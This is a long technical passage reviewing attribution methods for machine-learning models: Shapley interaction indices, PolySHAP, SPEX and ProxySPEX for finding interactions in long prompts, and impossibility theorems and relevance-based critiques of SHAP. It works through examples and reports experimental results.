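The absolute errors add up to 12 under both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, half the smallest total possible with one score per passage. Shapley-Taylor has errors of 4 on three sets, and Faith-Shap has errors of 2 on six sets.

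The third rule, n-Shapley values, comes from Bordt and von Luxburg (2023); the n in the name is the order, here k. It starts from an older quantity, the Shapley interaction index:

I(S) = the sum of m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) over all T that contain S

For a single part, I(S) is the Shapley value. The score of a set of k parts is I(S). The score of a smaller set is I(S) plus a correction for each larger set of up to k parts that contains it. The correction is −1/2 times the larger set's I if it has one extra part, 1/6 times its I if it has two, and so on, with the Bernoulli numbers as coefficients. At order 2, a part's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, a formula that Dhamdhere and colleagues also considered. In the example, A's score is 5 − (−12 + 6)/2 = 8, and all six scores equal those of Faith-Shap.

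The two rules differ once a term has four members. Suppose the output is 1 if four parts are all present and 0 otherwise. For an explanation of order 2, the rules give the following scores and predictions.

| Rule | Each part | Each pair | Predicted v, 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
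| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1/4 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |

### What each rule preserves

Shapley-Taylor gives the exact value of v for every set of fewer than k parts. This is useful for building an input up from nothing, but much less useful for removals. In a prompt of 100 passages, order 2 is guaranteed to give the exact effect only of removing 99 or all 100 of them. In the example, it predicts an effect of 4 for removing A, although the leave-one-out score correctly gives 0.

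Applying the same rule to the removal effects r instead of v reverses this. The scores become 0, 0 and 12 for the single passages, 14 for AB and −4 for each of the other pairs. The predictions for single removals are now exact, but the prediction for removing both A and B is 14, when the true effect is 18. Faith-Shap makes the same predictions whether it fits v or r, because it gives a set and its complement the same weight.

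Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor can miss everything that happens in groups of intermediate size. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them, so one person alone achieves 0. In larger groups, each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.2 through poor cooperation. The payoff of all eleven is therefore 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. At order 2, all 66 Shapley-Taylor scores are zero, although five people together achieve 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which predicts about 2.9 for five people but wrongly predicts 0.95 for one.

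Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example that favours their own rule, Shapley-Taylor. Three features each add 1 to the output, and all three together add a further c. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. The order-2 formula for n-Shapley values gives each feature 1 − c/6 and each pair c/2. (The paper prints 1 − c/3 for each feature, but then the scores do not sum to the total of 3 + c.) With c = 12, this formula gives each feature −1, although adding a feature never lowers the output. Faith-Shap gives the same scores as n-Shapley values here.

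Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied their index to real models. In a classifier of film reviews, the interaction capturing the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in the output. In a model of Boston house prices, most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes, probably because the features are correlated. Computing exact scores requires evaluating every subset of features, so for text they first used attributions such as Integrated Gradients to choose a few influential words, then computed interactions among those. This selection could miss a word that matters only in combination with others.

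Under all three rules, splitting each interaction score equally among its members gives every part its Shapley value, because the resulting totals satisfy Shapley's four axioms. For A, the Shapley-Taylor scores give 6 − 10/2 + 8/2 = 5, and the Faith-Shap scores give 8 − 12/2 + 6/2 = 5.

### Regression on chosen interactions

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate Shapley values. It fits a polynomial to a sample of subsets, using Kernel SHAP's weights, and then splits each fitted interaction equally among the features in it. When the polynomial contains all interactions up to order k and the sample covers every subset, the fitted coefficients are the Faith-Shap scores.

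They proved that the exact fit gives the correct Shapley values whichever interactions the analyst includes. In the three-passage example, if the analyst includes only the pair A and B, the best fit is 8 for each passage and −6 for the pair. Splitting the −6 equally between A and B gives the correct Shapley values of 5, 5 and 8. However, the polynomial predicts 10 for A and B together, where the true value is 6, and 8 for C alone, where the true value is 0.

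The choice of interactions does matter when the sample is limited, because a closer fit leaves smaller errors for random sampling to amplify. Fumagalli and colleagues tested 15 prediction problems with 8 to 101 features, using up to 20,000 model evaluations for each. With ordinary random sampling, including pairs reduced the error, and including triples reduced it further when the sample was large enough. The gains were modest in problems with 60 or more features, because the method could include only a small share of the possible triples, which number 166,650 for 101 features.

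They also explained why Kernel SHAP works better when it samples each subset together with its complement. They proved that, with enough such pairs, Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same estimates as the polynomial with all pairwise interactions, even though it fits none of those interactions. Experiments suggested that a polynomial with triples likewise gives the same estimates as one that also includes sets of four, and they conjectured that the pattern continues.

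A short argument that is not in the paper explains both results. Any v is the sum of two functions, one that takes the same value on a set and its complement, and one that takes opposite values on them. With paired samples, the fit of each function does not affect the fit of the other, and only the second function affects the Shapley values. Going from an odd order to the next even order adds flexibility only to the fit of the first, so the Shapley value estimates cannot change.

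PolySHAP still outputs Shapley values, with all their errors in predicting the effects of removing features. The interactions it fits would predict these effects better, but its last step merges them into the single-feature scores.

### SPEX: finding large interactions in a long prompt

Regression needs a list of candidate interactions, and a prompt of 100 sentences has more than 75 million sets of five. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing them by borrowing methods from digital communication. They assume that a few interactions account for most of the model's behaviour and choose the masked versions of the prompt so that they can identify those few.

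SPEX writes v as a sum of parity terms, one for each set T, instead of the AND patterns used so far. The term for T is added when an even number of T's members are missing and subtracted when an odd number are. The coefficient of a single part is half its Banzhaf value, so A's coefficient is 3 in the three-passage example. Small errors in v cause only small errors in these coefficients, but can cause large errors in the interaction terms, which add and subtract many values of v. Simple formulas then convert the parity terms into interaction terms, Shapley values or any of the other scores.

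SPEX starts with eight random masks and combines them in all 256 possible ways. A combination hides a part if an odd number of the chosen masks cover it. SPEX runs the model on all 256 combinations and applies a Fourier transform to the outputs, which produces 256 sums. Each parity term contributes to exactly one sum, so if large terms are rare, many of the sums contain just one large term.

SPEX finds out which set a large term belongs to by repeating the queries with an extra mask applied to each. The extra mask reverses the sign of every term whose set has an odd number of members under it. The pattern of reversals over several extra masks identifies the set. Kang and colleagues take these masks from an error-correcting code, which can recover the set even if smaller terms in the same sum have corrupted some of the signs. The code in their experiments is suited to sets of up to about five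 parts.

SPEX does this with three independent groups of masks. Two large terms that share a sum in one group usually fall into different sums in another. When SPEX identifies a term, it subtracts that term from the sums in all three groups. This can expose further terms, and SPEX continues until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews that DistilBERT classified and on two question sets, HotpotQA and DROP, that Llama-3.2-3B answered from a text. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting. The parts were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP and the film reviews. For the reviews, v was the model's logit for a positive verdict. For the questions, v was based on the probability of the model's original answer. With the settings used for the table, SPEX needed 16,128 queries for the shortest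 inputs, 31,488 for inputs of 93 to 215 parts and 43,008 for the longest.

The table shows R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. The additive column shows the better result of LIME and Banzhaf values. The next column shows the best result from competing methods that list all interactions up to order 2, 3 or 4, where that was feasible.

| Input | Terms SPEX kept | SPEX | Additive scores | Listed interactions |
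|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | |
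| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | |

SPEX had a higher R² than additive scores in every row, by margins from 0.07 on the longest DROP texts to 0.49 on the shortest HotpotQA ones. Listing all the pairs sometimes worked as well as SPEX where it was feasible. Shapley values did far worse than the other additive scores, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews, partly because they give more weight to very small and very large subsets, while the test masks hide about half of the input.

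Some of the interactions SPEX found also made sense to a reader. In one HotpotQA text with 128 sentences, its largest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

### ProxySPEX: fewer queries

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by using a pattern they found in SPEX's results. When a set had one of the largest parity terms, the sets formed by leaving out one member tended to have large terms too. They ran SPEX on 20 inputs from each of two tasks until its R² exceeded 0.9, and on average more than 80% of these smaller sets were also among the largest.

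Decision trees suit this pattern, because a tree reaches a combination of three parts only by splitting on them one after another. ProxySPEX therefore works as follows:

1. It hides a random selection of parts, records the model's output, and repeats this for many selections.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the output from the selection.
3. It reads the parity terms off the trees. At each split, the terms that don't involve the splitting part are the average of those in the two branches, and the terms that do involve it are half the difference.
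4. It keeps the largest terms and, if this improves predictions on held-out data, re-estimates them by regression on the original outputs.

The tests covered film reviews and DROP texts of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 image patches and words. The models were DistilBERT for reviews, a Llama 3 model for DROP and HotpotQA questions, and CLIP for photographs. The number of queries ranged from 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n, where n is the number of features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for a text split into 100 sentences.

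Averaged over the tasks, ProxySPEX's R² was roughly 15 to 25% higher than that of an additive fit with an L1 penalty, the kind ContextCite uses. As queries increased, ProxySPEX kept improving after the additive fit had stopped. On reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries. Fumagalli and colleagues report that, for estimating Shapley values, ProxySPEX beats Kernel SHAP only when there are fewer than about five queries per feature, and does about as well with more.

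Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model with 5,000 random subsets of the heads, measured its accuracy on 120 history questions, and used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining questions, the resulting models were more accurate than models pruned using an additive fit, at every size and for early, middle and late layers. Each random subset kept about half the heads, so both heads in any given pair were missing in about a quarter of the runs. Backup heads are therefore much more likely to be detected than in ablations that remove only a few per cent of the components.

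### Are there only a few important interactions?

Both methods depend on sparsity, the assumption that a small number of terms is enough. The best evidence is that short lists of terms predict well. On long reviews, about 100 terms explained 76% of the variance, although the number of possible terms has more than 75 digits. In the ProxySPEX experiments, keeping about 200 terms from the fitted trees gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all of them, for both reviews and photographs. That comparison shows how many of the trees' terms can be dropped, but it does not measure what the trees missed.

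Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10^−100 per cent of all possible terms are non-zero in their surrogates. This is weak evidence about the model, because SPEX works with 768 sums and so can hardly return more than several hundred terms for any model.

The question-answering results are less favourable. On long HotpotQA and DROP texts, SPEX left between a third and half of the variance unexplained, which could be due to a shortage of queries. That doesn't explain the results on the shortest HotpotQA texts. A text of up to 14 sentences has at most 16,384 subsets, and SPEX made at least 16,128 queries. It still left 13% of the variance unexplained, which suggests that many small terms matter there. On the shortest reviews, SPEX fitted perfectly, but only by keeping an average of 37% of all possible terms.

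Sparsity also depends on whether v is written in interaction terms or parity terms. An output that needs ten parts at once has a single interaction term but 1,024 parity terms of equal size. The three-passage example has six non-zero interaction terms and eight non-zero parity terms, counting the one for the empty set.

The same calculation makes the pattern behind ProxySPEX less surprising. Any AND or OR of several parts has equally large parity terms for all its subsets, so a large term for a set comes with large terms for its subsets, even when the parts only have an effect together. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function built from ten random parity terms of five parts each, with no terms for their subsets. Removing the members of a set one at a time makes the output of such a function jump back and forth, and it is hard to think of a text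 that would make a language model behave like that.

Redundancy is a more realistic problem. If any one of ten copies of a fact is enough, each parity term for those copies is only 1/1,024 of the full effect, and a method that keeps the largest 200 terms will probably drop them all. As with the additive fit, this barely changes R², but the surrogate then predicts almost no effect from deleting every copy. Including interactions would in principle solve the problem, but only if the sample contains the removals that reveal those interactions.

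### Reading many signed terms

An explanation with 100 or 200 terms is hard to use even when it is accurate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say interactions are harder to parse than single scores. Even in the three-passage example, a reader who wants to know the effect of removing A has to find four of the seven terms and notice that they cancel.

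A pair's interaction score depends on the convention used to define it, so its sign can also mislead. People tend to take a positive score to mean that the two features work together and a negative one to mean that they duplicate each other.

| Pair | Interaction term of v | Same term computed from r | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Parity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −6 | 18 | −10 | −12 | −3 |
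| A and C | 12 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |

All these numbers are for the same model. Switching from v to r turns the redundancy of A and B into synergy, as it does for OR, and makes the interaction between A and C disappear.

Butler and colleagues had a similar difficulty with training images. They applied ProxySPEX to the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on halves of CIFAR-10, and looked for groups of training images that jointly affect a prediction. Many of the groups with negative interactions were near-duplicates, as expected. But their rule labelled one pair of redundant bird pictures synergistic, because interactions among larger groups that included these pictures changed the meaning of the pair's term.

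Interaction scores can still suggest removals worth testing. Kang and colleagues gave models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a final sentence about not having stretched before pulling the lever, even though that sentence gives another reason not to pull it. When they deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

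A user can also have a program choose which parts to remove. Both SPEX and ProxySPEX produce a formula that predicts the output for any subset of the parts. Standard integer programming software can use this formula to quickly find the 10 or 20 parts whose joint removal should change the output most. With the largest number of queries tested, removing the parts chosen this way with ProxySPEX changed the models' outputs over 20% more than removing those with the highest additive scores. The user can check the predicted effect by running the model once more without the chosen parts.

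## What users can infer from scores that sum to the output

People often use attribution scores to learn what the model does when a feature changes near its actual value, rather than when it is removed. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and an engineer wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. But a score compares the feature's actual value with a baseline that may be far away. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that for many methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the scores alone cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than a coin toss.

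### Reading a score as a test

The result covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the same as before, except that the baseline output may be an average over a distribution of baselines. Linearity applies to additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Together, the two conditions determine every score in an additive model. Feature j gets f_j at its actual value minus the average of f_j over the baselines.

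The theorem also needs a reasonably flexible class of models, one that can represent piecewise linear functions. Networks of ReLU units can.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about how the output responds when one feature varies within a distance δ of its actual value. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over this range, and the alternative is that it changes significantly. For the loan, the test has to distinguish a rising output from a falling one. A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one.

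A perfect test has 1 for both. A coin that rejects 30% of the time, whatever the scores are, has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and for any such coin the two sum to 1. The theorem is that no test based on complete and linear scores can guarantee more than this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both quantities are worst cases over the models that the user has not ruled out.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

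The proof changes a model only at inputs outside the range the user cares about. Suppose a feature has the value 10, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values from 9 to 11. Each of these models connects the outputs shown with straight lines.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 9 | Output at 10 | Output at 11 | Score | Near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Flat |
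| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Rising |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Falling |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Flat |
| E | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Rising |

By completeness, the feature's score is the output at 10 minus the output at 0. Models A, B and C make the same prediction and give the feature the same score, but an applicant should leave the feature alone in A, raise it in B and lower it in C. Users also can't infer from a score of 0 that the feature has no effect, because it has none in D but a clear effect in E. B and E give the feature different scores even though the two models are identical from 9 to 11.

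Suppose a test rejects "flat" with probability p when the score is 3. The test uses only the score, so this probability is the same for A and B. The test's specificity is then at most 1 − p because of A, and its sensitivity is at most p because of B, so the two sum to at most 1. Using other features' scores as well doesn't improve the test, because one can add the same functions of those features to both models, and by linearity those scores will also match.

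The construction works only if the baseline is outside the range the user cares about. With a baseline of 9, models A, B and C would score 0, 1 and −1. These scores at least have the right signs, although a model's output could still rise and fall between 9 and 10.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so users who know something else about the model may be able to infer more from its scores. A lender who has forced the model never to penalise a higher income can rule out C and draw a stronger conclusion from a positive score, but the guarantee comes from the constraint on the model.

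### Perfect removal scores are not enough

All five models have a single feature, so they trivially satisfy the all-subsets condition, and adding separate functions of other features does not change this. Yet a user cannot tell from the scores whether the output rises or falls near the input.

The random-guessing theorem is a separate limit from the all-subsets conflict in the earlier sections. That conflict comes from interactions within one model, while the theorem compares different models that share the same scores and holds even without interactions. The theorem also extends to occlusion and Banzhaf values. Neither is complete in general, but on additive models with a fixed baseline they give the same scores as Integrated Gradients, so the same five models are counterexamples for them too.

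The theorem is about what users can learn from attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to summarise the theorem as a proof that the two "cannot coexist".

### Tests on trained networks

Training might not produce models like C and E, so a worst case need not be typical. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by repeatedly training neural networks to high accuracy on real data, computing SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and comparing the scores with how the networks behaved. For recourse, they looked at whether the output rose or fell as a feature increased, using data that included a wine-quality dataset. For spurious features, they looked at whether the output stayed flat or varied as a feature changed, using data that included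 the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The paper plots true positives against true negatives. The curves lie close to the diagonal that a biased coin would produce, so on these tasks the scores were about as uninformative in practice as the theorem allows. The paper also plots accuracy, and the tests did not beat guessing on that measure either. Accuracy is easier to misread because if the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rising" is right 80% of the time without looking at any scores.

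These experiments are stronger evidence about ordinary networks than the theorem is, but they cover only particular datasets and tasks. The scores could still help with other questions, or with models whose output changes smoothly and slowly with the input.

### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then answer it by running the model. To find out whether a feature matters near x, one can try random values of it within δ and see whether the output changes. If the output is truly constant, this test never raises a false alarm. For a model whose output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, they give the sensitivity after n runs as

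1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

where ε is the size of the change that the user wants to detect. For example, let L be 10, δ be 1 and ε be 0.05. Each run then has a 1% chance of revealing the change, and 300 runs find it with a probability of 95%.

The formula seems to underestimate the number of runs needed if "a change of size ε" means that the output somewhere in the range differs from f(x) by at least ε. The output could stay constant until just before the edge of the range and then climb by ε at the maximum slope L. A random value lands on that slope with probability ε/(2Lδ), a quarter of the figure in the formula, so the user would need about 1,200 runs. In this example, slightly more than 200 evenly spaced values, including both ends of the range, are certain to reveal the change, because no bump of height 0.05 can fit between neighbouring values.

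A few hundred runs take little compute for a small model and one feature. The number of runs grows quickly if several features can change together, since a grid with the same spacing needs over 40,000 runs for two features. The user also has to know L or a trustworthy upper bound on it, and such a bound is rarely available for large networks.

Users can answer some questions by running the model once. In the three-passage example, they can edit the revenue figure in passage A so that it differs from the one in passage B, then ask again to see whether the answer changes. The Shapley values of 5, 5 and 8 can't show this, because no removal ever makes the passages disagree. A model that relies on A when the two disagree can therefore have the same seven removal effects, and hence the same Shapley values, as a model that relies on B.

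### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* without choosing a task. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that make the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the models that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation counts as informative if this second step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

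By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative when the user knows that the slopes and curvature are low. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties along with the explanation, or show that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

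"Uninformative" is a technical term here, and it slightly overstates the result. Knowing that the feature's score and the output are both 3 rules out models D and E, but the remaining models can still behave in almost any way near the input. The finding also applies to gradients, which are not complete, so dropping completeness does not solve the problem by itself.

### Relevant features with a score of zero

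A third line of criticism compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, a 2023 paper, showed that even exact Shapley values can contradict this definition, so the contradiction does not come from the approximations that software uses.

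*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. All four combinations are equally likely, and the input is (1, 1). With the paper's parameter α set to 1, the outputs are as follows.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. But the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2.

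The average output is 0. Knowing only feature 1 raises the expected output to 1, knowing only feature 2 raises it to 2, and knowing both gives 1. Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. This kind of cancellation would show up in Kumar and colleagues' residuals. Feature 2 adds 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 1. The leave-one-out scores are −1 for feature 1 and, correctly, 0 for feature 2, which is irrelevant.

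For classifiers, leave-one-out always gives irrelevant features a score of 0, because the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. It can also give relevant features a score of 0. This happens with OR, where each feature is relevant because it is sufficient on its own.

Earlier examples of this kind treated class labels as numbers, which invited the objection that they were artificial. Létoffé and colleagues respond with continuous regression models that have the same two scores, and with Boolean classifiers. The smallest form of one Boolean construction works like a switch that selects which of two sensors a model reads. If the switch selects sensor 2 and both sensors read 1, the output is 1. The switch is relevant because it and sensor 2 together guarantee the output, and neither does so alone. But its Shapley value is 0, while sensor 2 gets 3/8 and the unread sensor gets 1/8.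 Létoffé and colleagues also prove that for any number of features that is four or more, some Boolean classifier gives its largest score, in absolute value, to an irrelevant feature.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, searched published decision trees for inputs where an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. They found this for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) in a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 in a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. These counts weight every possible combination of feature values equally, so they do not measure how often a doctor would meet the problem. For one patient, the meningitis tree's diagnosis followed from age together with either the home district or the absence of vomiting. The absence of small red spots on the skin was irrelevant but scored −0.14, while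 the district and the absence of vomiting each scored 0.04.

### What can be said for SHAP

SHAP's critics are the main source for replies in its defense. Huang and Marques-Silva list objections to their earlier reports and answer them. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected the related paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which refers readers to the public reviews.

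One objection, which has some force, is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the two-feature example, feature 2 determines whether the output is −5 or 3 when feature 1 is 0, and v averages over those cases. Feature 2 therefore changes v, so the null-player axiom does not require its score to be 0. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that a score of 0 is misleading for the only feature that matters for a prediction. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promoted Shapley values in 2010 by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Most readers would take that to mean the prediction being explained, and the claim is false in that sense.

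Using a different v, such as one with a fixed baseline, does not always avoid the problem. In the two-feature example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives the relevant feature a score of 2 and the irrelevant one a score of 4. Huang and Marques-Silva report that their initial experiments with baselines went even worse, but they give no figures.

They dismiss the complaint that their classifiers are too simple by saying that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. A counterexample does refute the claim that Shapley values always reflect relevance, but it does not show whether the values usually fail to do so, which someone choosing a tool would want to know.

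The critics have since come to agree in part with the defenders. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual choice of v and keeps the Shapley value itself. One v that respects relevance is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score 0 and relevant ones always score more than 0. In the example with the switch, this v is the glove game, with sensor 2 as the left-hand glove, so sensor 2 gets 2/3 and the switch and sensor 1 get 1/6 each. These scores still mispredict removals, because freeing the switch or sensor 1 alone leaves the prediction guaranteed, while freeing both does not.

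### Rankings that change after retraining

Even a ranking that suits one model may change when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can order every pair of features while being both faithful to each model and stable across retrained models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they recommend averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found that attributions from accurate models trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.
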